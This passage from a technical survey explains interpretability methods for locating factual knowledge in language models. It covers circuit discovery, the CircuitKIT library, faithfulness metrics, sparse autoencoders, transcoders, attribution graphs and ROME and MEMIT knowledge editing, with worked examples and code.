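The number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components, so ACDC quickly becomes impractical for larger models. (Syed and colleagues call its cost exponential in the number of nodes, but the algorithm tests each edge only once.)

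Hanna and colleagues compared the two gradient methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small. In the task closest to factual recall, the model must continue "Tirana, the capital of" with "Albania". At every circuit size, EAP-IG circuits scored at least 0.2 higher on faithfulness than EAP circuits on this task. On subject–verb agreement, EAP found no usable circuit with fewer than 1,000 edges. On IOI, however, with logit difference as the metric, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits based on real patching exceeded 0.8.

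The same experiments show why shared components are weak evidence of a shared mechanism. The circuit for naming a word's category (diamonds are gems) and the one for naming a capital's country had a node overlap of 0.58. The category circuit scored 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit scored only 0.2 on the category task. By contrast, the circuits for naming a capital's country and a country's capital worked well on each other's prompts, so GPT-2 small seems to use similar components in both directions.

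### Knowledge circuits

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, applied this approach to stored knowledge, mainly in GPT-2 medium. They modified the ACDC code to replace edges with zeros instead of values from a corrupted prompt, and to remove an edge if zeroing it barely lowered the log-probability of the correct answer. For each of 14 relations, they built a circuit from facts the model mostly knew and then ran the circuit alone. They counted the circuit's output as correct if the right answer was among the ten highest-scoring tokens.

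| Relation | Edges | Circuit, facts used to build it | Full model, new facts | Circuit, new facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark to country | 278 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Country to language | 329 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Country to capital | 451 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Fruit to inside colour | 433 | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| Average of all 14 | | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.47 |

Yao and colleagues emphasise that circuits with less than 10% of the graph keep over 70% of the model's performance on average, but the fruit circuit keeps only a fifth of it. Random circuits of the same size scored zero everywhere, but they are a weak comparison because setting most of a model's connections to zero at random is likely to break it.

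Some circuits beat the full model on new facts. One proposed explanation is that the model's other components add noise. A less interesting explanation is that a circuit built from landmark prompts promotes country names in general. The right country could then often appear among the circuit's top ten predictions without the circuit using any information about the landmark. One could test this by checking whether the circuit ranks the correct country above equally common wrong ones.

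The circuits also suggest that attention heads have different roles. Some, which Yao and colleagues call mover heads, attend from the last token to the subject and transfer information about it. Relation heads attend to the words that express the relation, such as "official language", and promote related tokens. The correct answer usually becomes decodable in the middle to late layers, and later layers raise its probability. These findings fit Meng and colleagues' proposal that attention copies a subject's properties to the end of the prompt, and add a role for heads that attend to the relation. Retrieval appears to be spread across many layers in GPT-2 but more concentrated in TinyLlama.

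Yao and colleagues found that when the model gave a false answer, the circuit either lacked an effective mover head or had one that picked up the wrong information. *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (2025) uses knowledge circuits to study a related error, in which one piece of knowledge overshadows another.

### CircuitKIT

Most circuit-finding methods come as separate research code with incompatible outputs. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) describe a common library, CircuitKIT, in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*. The company Lexsi Labs released it in July 2026. A basic run on a factual task looks like this:

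```python
from circuitkit import Pipeline

pipe = Pipeline("gpt2", task="capital_country")
pipe.discover(algorithm="eap-ig", level="node")
report = pipe.evaluate(pillars=["patching", "ablation"])
```

Every discovery method produces the same kind of record, called `CircuitScores`. It holds the task, the model, the algorithm and its settings, the level of detail (whole components or single neurons) and a score for each component. Users can save the record, evaluate it later or pass it to modules that prune, edit or steer the model, without converting formats.

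CircuitKIT includes 13 discovery algorithms. Its developers rate six as stable, having tested them on GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and Qwen models:

- EAP, EAP-IG and EAP-GP, a variant that replaces the straight path between the prompts with a curved one;
- ACDC;
- IBCircuit, which trains a mask that keeps as few components as possible while preserving the answer;
- CD-T, which divides each activation into relevant and irrelevant parts and follows both through the model.

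They have validated the other seven only with GPT-2 on IOI. IBCircuit and CD-T need no corrupted prompts.

CircuitKIT can build pairs of clean and corrupted prompts from a user's own table. A user with columns for landmarks and cities writes a template such as "{landmark} is located in the city of", plus a corrupted version that draws on other columns. CircuitKIT fills in the rows and, by default, drops any pair whose prompts differ in token length, because EAP compares activations position by position. In a test with 334 rows of jailbreak data, this removed 69. If the user has only clean prompts, CircuitKIT can make corrupted ones by swapping a named entity for another of the same type. When it imports a dataset from Hugging Face, it also checks whether the model answers correctly often enough and whether answers are single tokens, then rates the data green, yellow or red.

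Six diagnostics evaluate the circuit:

- **Patching** gives everything outside the circuit its corrupted values and measures faithfulness.
- **Ablation** does the same with zeros or averages.
- **Stability** compares circuits from different samples of the data.
- **Robustness** changes the prompts, for example by paraphrasing them.
- **Baselines** compare the circuit with random or weight-based selections of the same size.
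- **Generalisation** tries the circuit on a related task.

Seth and colleagues ran the six stable algorithms on IOI in GPT-2 small and checked how many of 15 known heads appeared among each algorithm's 15 top components:

| Algorithm | Patching | Ablation with zeros | Known heads found | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.00 | 0.88 | 9 | 66 |
| EAP-IG | 1.00 | 0.70 | 9 | 87 |
| EAP-GP | 1.00 | 0.22 | 10 | 140 |
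| ACDC | 0.21 | 0.04 | 2 | 3,322 |
| IBCircuit | 0.49 | 0.71 | 5 | 63 |
| CD-T | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0 | 25 |

CD-T scored well on both faithfulness measures, but none of the known heads were among its top-ranked components, 12 of which were MLPs. Seth and colleagues attribute ACDC's low scores to the conversion of its edges into a fixed number of nodes, so the scores are probably weak evidence about the original algorithm.

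They then ran EAP-IG on IOI and the later-year task in six models, from GPT-2 small to the 2.8-billion-parameter Phi-2. Patching scores were at least 0.91 throughout. The overlap between circuits from different samples was 0.80 to 0.92, measured as shared components divided by all components in either circuit.

These numbers are less impressive than they look because the tests used a setting that removes only 30% of the components (in Llama 3.2 1B, for example, it keeps 371 of 528). A model that has lost its least important 30% should still perform well. Two random selections of 70% of the components would overlap by about 0.54. The stability test also used only three samples. The circuits beat random ones of the same size, but on IOI in Gemma 2 2B the advantage was only 1.2-fold.

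CircuitKIT builds on version 2 of TransformerLens, so anyone using TransformerBridge needs a separate installation for now. Support for version 3 is planned. Its source-available licence allows free use of CircuitKIT for research, evaluation, education and audits but prohibits commercial use.

### Faithfulness depends on the ablation

CircuitKIT reports patching and ablation scores separately because they can rank circuits differently. In the IOI results, EAP-IG scores higher than CD-T on patching (1.00 against 0.89) but lower on ablation (0.70 against 1.00). A circuit involved in refusing harmful requests in Qwen2.5 1.5B scored 0.85 on patching and −2.61 on ablation. The ablation score is negative because setting everything outside the circuit to zero pushed the refusal measure below its level on harmless requests.

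Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, trace such disagreements to choices that researchers often treat as details. An experimenter has to decide

- how finely to divide the model;
- whether to replace nodes, edges or whole paths;
- which values to insert;
- which token positions to change;
- whether to damage a clean run or repair a corrupted one;
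- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else.

A comparison of seven earlier studies found that no two had made the same choices. Even the original study of the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit was inconsistent, because it specified the circuit in terms of edges but tested it by replacing nodes.

The values inserted outside the circuit affect how much the circuit has to do. As in activation patching, using values from a prompt about a similar landmark tests only what distinguishes the Space Needle from that landmark. If the inserted values are zeros, the circuit has to do everything, including the grammar, and the model may enter unfamiliar states, as it can with noise. Average values fall in between because they preserve whatever is constant across the averaged prompts.

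Which score to use depends on the question. Corrupted values from a similar landmark seem better for finding which components select Seattle over Rome, while zeros suit testing whether a circuit could work with the rest of the model removed. Yao and colleagues used zeros and Hanna and colleagues used corrupted values, so their faithfulness scores for geographical facts aren't comparable.

### When attribution patching fails

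Attribution scores have an error of their own, whatever the ablation. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the true effect of changing an activation by $\delta$ as

$$\Delta = \nabla M \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\, \delta + \text{remainder}$$

The first term is the attribution score. The second depends on $H$, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes. This curvature was found to come mostly from the layers after the patched component, so corrections based on the component's own curvature don't work.

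Their correction adds the second term, which takes one extra backward pass per component. They divide the size of that term by the size of the attribution score to get a reliability score, and recommend distrusting the estimate for any component that scores above about 0.3. In the earlier EAP example, the attribution score was −1.0 and the true effect was −1.5. If the second term were −0.4, the corrected value would be −1.4, and the reliability score would be 0.4, high enough to flag the original estimate. For large changes, the method splits $\delta$ into several steps and corrects each one.

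The error below is the average over the five attention heads, neurons or other components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

| Model and task | Attribution | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia 410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
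| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |

The five-step correction nearly eliminates the error on IOI in two of these models, while a single step increases it in Pythia. Zhang and Wang report that the one-step version reduces error on attention heads by 72–90%, but in their main comparison only one of 14 model-task pairs improves by more than 62%.

The correction helps little on factual recall. Across the five models tested, the error after five steps was still 32% to 64%. This may be partly because the corruption replaced the token at a fixed position with a random one. Swapping in a similar landmark might cause a smaller change and a smaller error. Until someone tests that, good results on IOI are a poor guide to how well attribution patching works on facts.

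For a fact such as the Space Needle's location, it seems safer to use EAP-IG only to shortlist components and then patch those directly. Syed and colleagues similarly suggest running ACDC on the edges that EAP keeps. Guided-AP, a later method by Zhang, Wang and a colleague, uses a few exact patching results to correct the remaining estimates. The shortlist has to be fairly long. In GPT-2 small, one head with a known role in IOI had the seventh-largest effect when patched directly, but attribution patching ranked it 27th.

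## Inspecting learned features and the links between them

Direct patching can confirm that an MLP or an attention head matters for recalling a fact, but it doesn't show what the component represents. Labelling single neurons often doesn't help either, because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train separate networks to split activations into features, directions that are each meant to represent one concept. Open-source tools can label these features and trace how they lead to an answer.

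### Why single neurons are hard to read

A neuron that fires for many concepts is called polysemantic. According to *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), this happens because models probably have to represent far more concepts than they have neurons. Neurons also tend to have non-zero activations much of the time, so it is hard to tell when one is really active.

Suppose a layer has two neurons but must represent three concepts: towers, Texas and jazz. It can represent each concept as a different direction, such as (1, 0) for towers, (0, 1) for Texas and (0.6, 0.8) for jazz. The first neuron then fires for towers and jazz, and the second for Texas and jazz, so neither neuron can be labelled with a single concept.

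### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover such directions. It encodes an activation $h$ as a longer vector $z$ and then decodes $z$ back into an approximation of $h$:

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \tilde h = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that feature's direction. The function $f$ prevents negative values. The simplest choice is ReLU, which replaces them with zero, while Top-k keeps only the $k$ largest entries. With ReLU, training typically minimises

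$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \tilde h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The first term penalises reconstruction error and the second penalises activity, so the SAE learns to describe each activation with few features. According to Hanna and colleagues, $z$ is often at least 32 times as long as $h$.

Three features are enough for the two-neuron layer. Let the rows of $W_{\text{enc}}$ be (5, 0), (0, 5) and (3, 4), every entry of $b_{\text{enc}}$ be −4, and the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ be the three concept directions, with no decoder bias.

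| Content | $h$ | Before ReLU | $z$ | $\tilde h$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towers | (1, 0) | (1, −4, −1) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Texas | (0, 1) | (−4, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Jazz | (0.6, 0.8) | (−1, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Towers and Texas | (1, 1) | (1, 1, 3) | (1, 1, 3) | (2.8, 3.4) |

Each concept alone activates exactly one feature. A mixture of 0.6 towers and 0.8 Texas would also reconstruct jazz perfectly, but its penalty would be $1.4\lambda$ instead of $\lambda$, so the penalty favours a separate jazz feature. In the last row, where towers and Texas occur together, the SAE strongly activates the jazz feature even though jazz is absent, and the squared reconstruction error is 9. Larger SAEs can keep more directions apart, but they also make reconstruction errors.

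### Do features locate facts better than neurons?

*The Knowledge Microscope* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2025), from the same group as the query-localization study, directly compares features and neurons in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The features come from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's collection of SAEs for these models. For facts from an existing dataset, the researchers selected the most active features and the knowledge neurons identified by an attribution method from their earlier work. They removed each set and measured the drop in the probability of the correct answer as a fraction of its original value. To score interpretability, they had GPT-4o mini predict when a feature or neuron would be active and correlated its predictions with the real activations.

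| What they removed | Drop in probability | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Features of the residual stream after the MLP | 0.85 | 0.6 |
| Features of the MLP activations | about 0.77 | 0.6 |
| Knowledge neurons | about 0.45 | about 0.15 |

Removing one residual-stream feature lowered the probability by about 0.6, roughly three times the effect of removing one neuron. SAE features also beat directions from older statistical methods. On the 9B model, their interpretability was about twice that of independent component analysis (ICA), the strongest alternative. (The paper gives some results only as ratios, so the values marked "about" are calculated from those ratios.)

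The comparison of MLP features with neurons is fairer than the headline comparison, because the residual stream also contains the output of earlier layers. But removing a feature also changes other parts of the activation. A neuron can be set to zero directly, but a feature isn't part of the model, so Chen and colleagues encode the activation, set the feature to zero, decode the result and insert it in place of the original. This discards everything the SAE failed to capture. Some of the drop may therefore come from reconstruction error, and the paper's main text gives no result for inserting a reconstruction with all its features intact. A cleaner method is to subtract only the feature's own contribution, $z_i$ times its direction, from the original activation.

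To test how selective the features are, Chen and colleagues chose five relations and mixed facts about them with other facts, raising the share of chosen facts from 0% to 100% of a fixed total of 2,591. The features' average activation rose steadily with the share. The neurons were already active at 0%, and their activation changed little between 60% and 100%. This shows that features distinguish a group of relations from others. A feature for official languages in general would produce the same result, so the test can't show that a feature is specific to one fact.

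The erasure experiment by Chen and colleagues avoids the reconstruction problem, since the feature and neuron methods both change MLP weights. They taught the models 1,500 invented personal facts, such as social security numbers, and then tried to erase the facts by setting weights to zero. Feature-based erasure succeeded about 80% of the time on the original wording and 70% on other wordings, compared with 65% and 25% for neuron-based erasure. The models still answered about 70% of unrelated questions correctly after feature-based erasure, but only 20% after neuron-based erasure. This is the paper's best evidence for features, although facts added by fine-tuning may be stored differently from those learned in the original training. The group also calls its method of translating features into weights suboptimal.

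Some neurons, such as the entity neurons in Qwen2.5 7B, do better than these averages suggest. For the entities they respond to, an SAE may add little.

### Loading and browsing features

Training SAEs for every layer is expensive, so most users download existing ones. Decode Research's *SAELens* is a library for both training and loading them:

```python
from sae_lens import SAE

sae = SAE.from_pretrained(
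    sae_id="layer_12/width_16k/canonical",
    release="gemma-scope-2b-pt-res-canonical",
)
features = sae.encode(activations)
reconstructed = sae.decode(features)
```

This SAE has about 16,000 features for the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, where each vector has 2,304 entries. The activations can come from NNsight, TransformerLens or a plain hook, but they must be the same kind the SAE was trained on. Comparing `reconstructed` with `activations` shows how much the SAE misses on a given prompt.

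Gemma Scope 2 covers ten Gemma 3 models, including base and instruction-tuned versions. Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) report in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* that it contains more than 64 million features. Alibaba released Qwen-Scope, a collection for its own models, in May 2026.

Neuronpedia gives each feature a page with the texts that activate it most, the tokens it promotes and a box for testing new sentences. Users can search for features by label, or enter a text and see which features activate. For example, someone studying what a model knows about the Space Needle could enter the prompt and look at the features active on "Needle". In November 2026, Neuronpedia announced in *The Residual Stream* that it had added 8.6 million ordinary neurons from nine models, which makes it easier to check whether a neuron would have worked as well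 as a feature.

Most labels come from a language model that reads a feature's strongest examples, which may not be typical. A feature whose top twenty texts all mention California may respond weakly to every western state, and the label "California" would then be wrong for most of the texts that activate the feature. Hanna and colleagues describe displaying random examples from several bands of activation strength as a partial remedy. A user can also compare the feature's activation on the prompt under study with its activation in the labelled examples.

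Labels can also be too vague. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) report in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that the usual labelling methods produced descriptions like "snippets of code" for a model trained only on Python. They wrote a labeller for Python code that gave more specific descriptions, such as "for loop and its iterable".

### Steering with a "California" feature

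If a feature represents California, adding its direction to the residual stream should push the model's output towards California. In *MURANO*, Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026) tried this on the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B to demonstrate their framework for chaining interpretability steps. They ran six sentences containing "California" through a Gemma Scope SAE and ranked eight candidate features by their average activation on that word. They chose feature 1466, the first candidate whose three most promoted tokens were all variants of "California".

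At layer 20, for each new token, they added

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,\frac{d}{\lVert d \rVert}$$

where $d$ is the feature's direction and $\alpha$ the strength. They tested four unrelated prompts at strengths of 150, 420 and 2,000. At 420, two of the displayed continuations contained broken or repeated word fragments. At 2,000, all four collapsed into repetitions of "California" or "Sacramento".

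The repeated words suggest that the direction is related to California, but they are weak evidence about how the model uses it. Bayat Makou and colleagues say that the examples don't show coherent control of the topic, and that their selection doesn't show the feature responds only to California. Because $\alpha$ is fixed whatever the length of $h$, the added direction dominates the vector if $\alpha$ is much larger than $\lVert h \rVert$. Measuring the typical length of $h$ first would give a more sensible range of strengths. Another approach is to set the feature's activation to a chosen value, ideally one that occurs in ordinary text.

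### Transcoders

An SAE describes activations at one place in the model. To trace how one feature leads to another, a researcher also has to get through the MLPs, whose output isn't a linear function of their input. A transcoder replaces the MLP with something easier to follow. It uses the same two equations as an SAE, but it reads the MLP's input $x$ and learns to predict the MLP's output:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) \approx W_{\text{dec}}\, f(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

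This has the same form as Geva and colleagues' key–value interpretation of the MLP, except that it is trained so that only a few entries contribute to each output.

A per-layer transcoder approximates one MLP, while a cross-layer transcoder reads the input of one MLP and contributes to the predicted outputs of several layers. Hanna and colleagues say that cross-layer transcoders give sparser circuits but are harder to train. *CLT-Forge* (2026) presents a library for training them.

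### How circuit-tracer builds an attribution graph

An attribution graph shows which features led to a prediction and what activated each of them. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) built such graphs by extending paths one step at a time and keeping those with the highest attributions. circuit-tracer, which two Anthropic fellows developed, uses a later method from Anthropic that calculates all the direct effects on each node together:

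1. Run the prompt and replace each MLP with its transcoder. Add an error term equal to the real MLP output minus the transcoder's prediction, so that the model's output on this prompt stays the same.
2. Freeze the attention patterns and the scaling factors of the normalisation at their values from this run. The input to every feature is now a linear function of the token embeddings, earlier features and error terms.
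3. Take the most likely next tokens, up to ten or until they account for 95% of the probability. Run one backward pass from each to get the direct effect of every earlier node.
4. Do the same for the active features. The default limit is the 7,500 most influential ones.
5. Prune the graph, keeping the nodes and edges that account for most of the influence on the output.
6. Label the remaining features and group similar ones into "supernodes".
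7. Change some of the features in the real model and see whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

For per-layer transcoders, *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the effect of a source feature $s$ on a target feature $t$ as a product, which one can write as

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,\big(e_t^\top J\, d_s\big)$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source, $d_s$ its decoder direction and $e_t$ the encoder direction of the target. The matrix $J$ describes what the frozen attention and normalisation do to a vector on its way from $s$ to $t$.

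Suppose a "Texas" feature has activation 3 and direction (1, 2), an "Austin" feature has encoder direction (0.5, 0.5), and $J$ changes nothing. The effect of "Texas" on "Austin" is 3 × (0.5 + 1.0) = 4.5. If a "capital" feature adds 2.0 and an error term adds 1.5, the total input to the "Austin" feature is 8.0, ignoring biases. Nearly a fifth of that input comes from the error term, which nobody can interpret.

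Unlike edge attribution patching, this calculation needs no straight-line approximation, because steps 1 and 2 have made the model linear. But it is exact only for that frozen model. In the real model, weakening the "Texas" feature could change where later heads attend and which later features fire, which is why the test in step 7 matters.

circuit-tracer needs only a single prompt, whereas earlier software for feature circuits needed a dataset and a metric. The basic code is short:

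```python
from circuit_tracer import ReplacementModel, attribute

model = ReplacementModel.from_pretrained("google/gemma-2-2b", "gemma")
prompt = "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is"
graph = attribute(model, prompt)

# Set feature 3829 in layer 8, position 3, to 5.0
logits, activations = model.feature_intervention(
    prompt, [(8, 3, 3829, 5.0)])
```

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), attribution took seconds for the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen 3 and a minute or two for the 14-billion-parameter version. Labelling takes much longer, since people mostly do it by hand. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering method to reduce this work.

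### From Dallas to Austin

The model could complete the prompt in the code above by recalling that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin, or it could have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin. Researchers at Anthropic found an intermediate "Texas" node in their own models, and Hanna and colleagues reproduced the result in Gemma 2 2B with cross-layer transcoders. Their saved graph on Neuronpedia groups six features under "Texas", from layers 4 to 20, all at the token "Dallas". The intermediate step is therefore spread across layers, but it appears at the last subject token, as Meng and colleagues' causal tracing would suggest.

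For the intervention, they first built a graph for the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found features for California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to ten times their original value, limiting the intervention to layers 16 to 21. (Their chart of the results gives a slightly different wording of the prompt.)

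| Next token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "Austin" | 44.1% | 8.7% |
| "Sacramento" | not in top five | 30.3% |
| "San" | not in top five | 11.2% |
| "not" | 7.7% | 7.7% |

The new answer is the capital of the inserted state, which is good evidence that the model can use a representation of the state to choose the city. But the negative activations used in the experiment never occur in normal use, and ten times the original value may also be far outside the usual range, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the Texas features normally contribute. Setting them to zero without adding California would be a better test of whether the model needs them, and boosting unrelated features by the same factor would be a control.

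The published intervention covers only Gemma 2 2B. Lin and colleagues also show a Dallas–Austin graph that includes attention features. It presumably comes from Qwen3 1.7B, the model for which they announced such graphs, but they report no intervention on it.

Another example separates a fact from the language used to state it. Gemma 2 2B normally completes "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al" with "baloncesto en la NBA". When Hanna and colleagues set the features for Spanish to −2 times their original values, the model continued in English with "basket for the Boston Celtics". The sport stayed the same, but Jordan never played for the Celtics. One sample isn't enough to tell whether the intervention caused the mistake.

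### What the graph leaves out

If error nodes account for much of the influence on the answer, the graph may miss an important mechanism, so users should check that share before interpreting the rest of the graph. For example, a simple chain from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin" is less convincing if most of the input to "Austin" comes from error nodes.

Freezing the attention patterns hides another part of retrieval. The graph can show that information about Texas moved from "Dallas" to the last token, but not why a head attended to "Dallas". This gap is serious for factual recall, because attention probably carries the subject's properties to the end of the prompt. Lin and colleagues describe graphs that address it with sparse attention features and show which pairs of features made one position attend to another.

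Each graph also explains only one prompt. Hanna and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to combine several graphs into one account of a task. Causal traces and knowledge neurons vary considerably with wording, so a graph for one phrasing of a fact may not hold for another.

### Versions, models and licences

| Tool | Version | Models | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAELens | 6, first released in July 2025 | Any PyTorch model, given a suitable SAE | MIT |
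| Neuronpedia | Hosted service | About 40, from Pythia 70M to Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V4 Flash | MIT |
| circuit-tracer | 0.3.1 in January 2026, 0.5.0 on PyPI | Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen 3 up to 14B, gpt-oss 20B | Not stated on PyPI |

Not every Neuronpedia function works for every model. Dictionaries are separate from the tools and can have different licences. Chanin and colleagues do not name a licence in their announcement of Gemma Scope 2, so anyone planning to redistribute the weights should check the terms that come with the download.

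The circuit-tracer page on PyPI, Python's public package index, recommends installing the tool with `pip install circuit-tracer`. However, the package's build record points to a personal fork, not to the Decode Research repository cited on the same page. Researchers who want the official code can install it from the Decode Research repository.

By default, circuit-tracer also depends on HookedTransformer, which TransformerLens plans to remove. An alternative backend based on NNsight works with most Hugging Face models and is required for Gemma 3. According to the project's PyPI page, this backend is experimental, slower and less memory-efficient. A GPU with 15 GB of memory is enough for Gemma 2 2B.

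### Different dictionaries, different features

An attribution graph can contain only features that its dictionary includes. Chen and colleagues compared dictionaries of four sizes on Gemma 2 2B, the largest eight times the size of the smallest. The active features clustered in similar regions of the model at all four sizes, but the larger dictionaries split them into narrower features. For example, one "Texas" feature might become separate features for Texan cities, Texan politics and the word "Texas". The approximate location of a fact may therefore be fairly stable, while the number of features involved depends partly on the dictionary's size.

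Readable features don't prove that a dictionary has found the model's own concepts. Hanna and colleagues call the evaluation of feature labels an open question and cite Heap and colleagues' 2025 paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. A model with random weights has learned no facts, so plausible labels alone are poor evidence of knowledge. Scored tests such as SAEBench compare dictionaries more systematically.

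A user can rebuild the graph for a particular fact with another dictionary and check whether the same intermediate step appears. This is easiest with Gemma 2 2B, for which circuit-tracer offers one set of per-layer transcoders and two sets of cross-layer transcoders, the latter with about 426,000 and 2.5 million features respectively.

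## Testing a location by editing it

Most of the methods so far change a model's activations for one run. Knowledge editing changes its weights instead, so it seems to offer a direct test of where the model stores a fact. If a middle MLP stores the Space Needle's location, a small change to that MLP should make the model answer "Paris" and leave other facts intact. Meng and colleagues built an editor called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) to run this test on the layers that causal tracing had identified.

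A successful edit at layer 17 shows that this layer can control the answer, but not that it is the only layer that can. An edit at layer 5 might work just as well. Researchers therefore need to measure how well an edit works and compare it with edits elsewhere in the model.

### Four measures of an edit

Making a model repeat one new sentence is easy, so researchers usually check four things:

- **Success:** the model gives the new answer to the prompt used for the edit.
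- **Generality:** it also gives the new answer when someone rephrases the prompt.
- **Specificity:** facts about similar subjects stay the same. Pike Place Market, for example, should still be in Seattle.
- **Preserved general ability:** the model still writes fluent text and performs other tasks as well as before.

The names vary. Success also goes by efficacy or reliability, and specificity by locality.

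Meng and colleagues created a dataset for this purpose, CounterFact, with 21,919 false facts. Because the facts are false, the model is unlikely to know them already. An edit counts as successful if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one, which is lenient: a model that gives "Paris" 2% and "Seattle" 1% would pass. These are their results for GPT-2 XL, in per cent:

| Method | Success | Generality | Specificity |
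|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Changing knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Fine-tuning makes the model give the new answer for many neighbouring subjects too. Changing knowledge neurons has hardly any effect, which could mean that the attribution method identified the wrong neurons or the edit was too weak.

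ROME's edits also show up in freely generated text. After an edit that made medicine Pierre Curie's field, GPT-2 XL wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. It still called Robert Millikan, a physicist, an astronomer, as it had before the edit. An automatic fluency score hardly changed after ROME edits, but 15 volunteers who compared texts found ROME's somewhat less fluent than those from a constrained form of fine-tuning.

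### The ROME update

ROME changes one MLP's second matrix, $W_{\text{down}}$, written $W$ below. It needs the subject's key $k_*$, averaged over lead-in texts as before, and a value $v_*$ that encodes the new fact. To find the value, ROME uses gradient descent to search for an MLP output at the last subject token that makes the model say "Paris". A penalty discourages changes to how the model completes "Space Needle is a". The new matrix is

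$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

Here $v_* - Wk_*$ is the difference between ROME's target output and the layer's current output. The columns of $K$ are keys from a sample of Wikipedia text, and the matrix $C = KK^\top$ shows which directions those keys use heavily. Multiplying $k_*$ by $C^{-1}$ shrinks it in those directions, so the update changes the layer's outputs for those keys less. The denominator is a single number that scales the update so that $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$ exactly.

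Suppose the first entry of the output promotes "Seattle" and the second "Paris". Let

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad k_* = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad v_* = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix}, \quad C = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

This $C$ would result from a sample with the key (1, 0) four times and (0, 1) once. The current output $Wk_*$ is (3, 0), so the gap is (−3, 3). $C^{-1}k_*$ is (0.25, 1) and the denominator is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, which gives

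$$\hat{W} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -3 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.4 & -1.4 \\ 0.6 & 2.4 \end{pmatrix}$$

| Key | Output before | After ROME | After the same update without $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Needle (1, 1) | (3, 0) | (0, 3) | (0, 3) |
| Common key (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (1.4, 0.6) | (0.5, 1.5) |
| Rare key (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (−1.4, 2.4) | (−0.5, 1.5) |

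With $C$, the common key still favours "Seattle", and only the rare key switches to "Paris". A real layer has thousands of dimensions, so most keys should overlap much less than these.

Meng and colleagues tried ROME at each combination of layer and token in GPT-2 XL. Edits worked best at the last subject token, where generality peaked at layer 18, close to the causal tracing peak. They took this to confirm that they had found where the model stores facts. However, the edits work in only one direction. Changing the Space Needle's city doesn't change the model's answer when it is asked which landmark stands in Seattle.

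### How MEMIT spreads an edit over layers

ROME edits one fact at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, which can insert thousands of facts at once and spreads each change across several layers. In GPT-J, these are layers 3 to 8, where causal tracing suggested that the MLPs matter most.

MEMIT first finds a residual vector $z$ for the last subject token at layer 8 that would make the model give the new answer. It then works upwards from layer 3, and asks each layer $l$ to add

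$$r^l = \frac{z - h^L}{L - l + 1}$$

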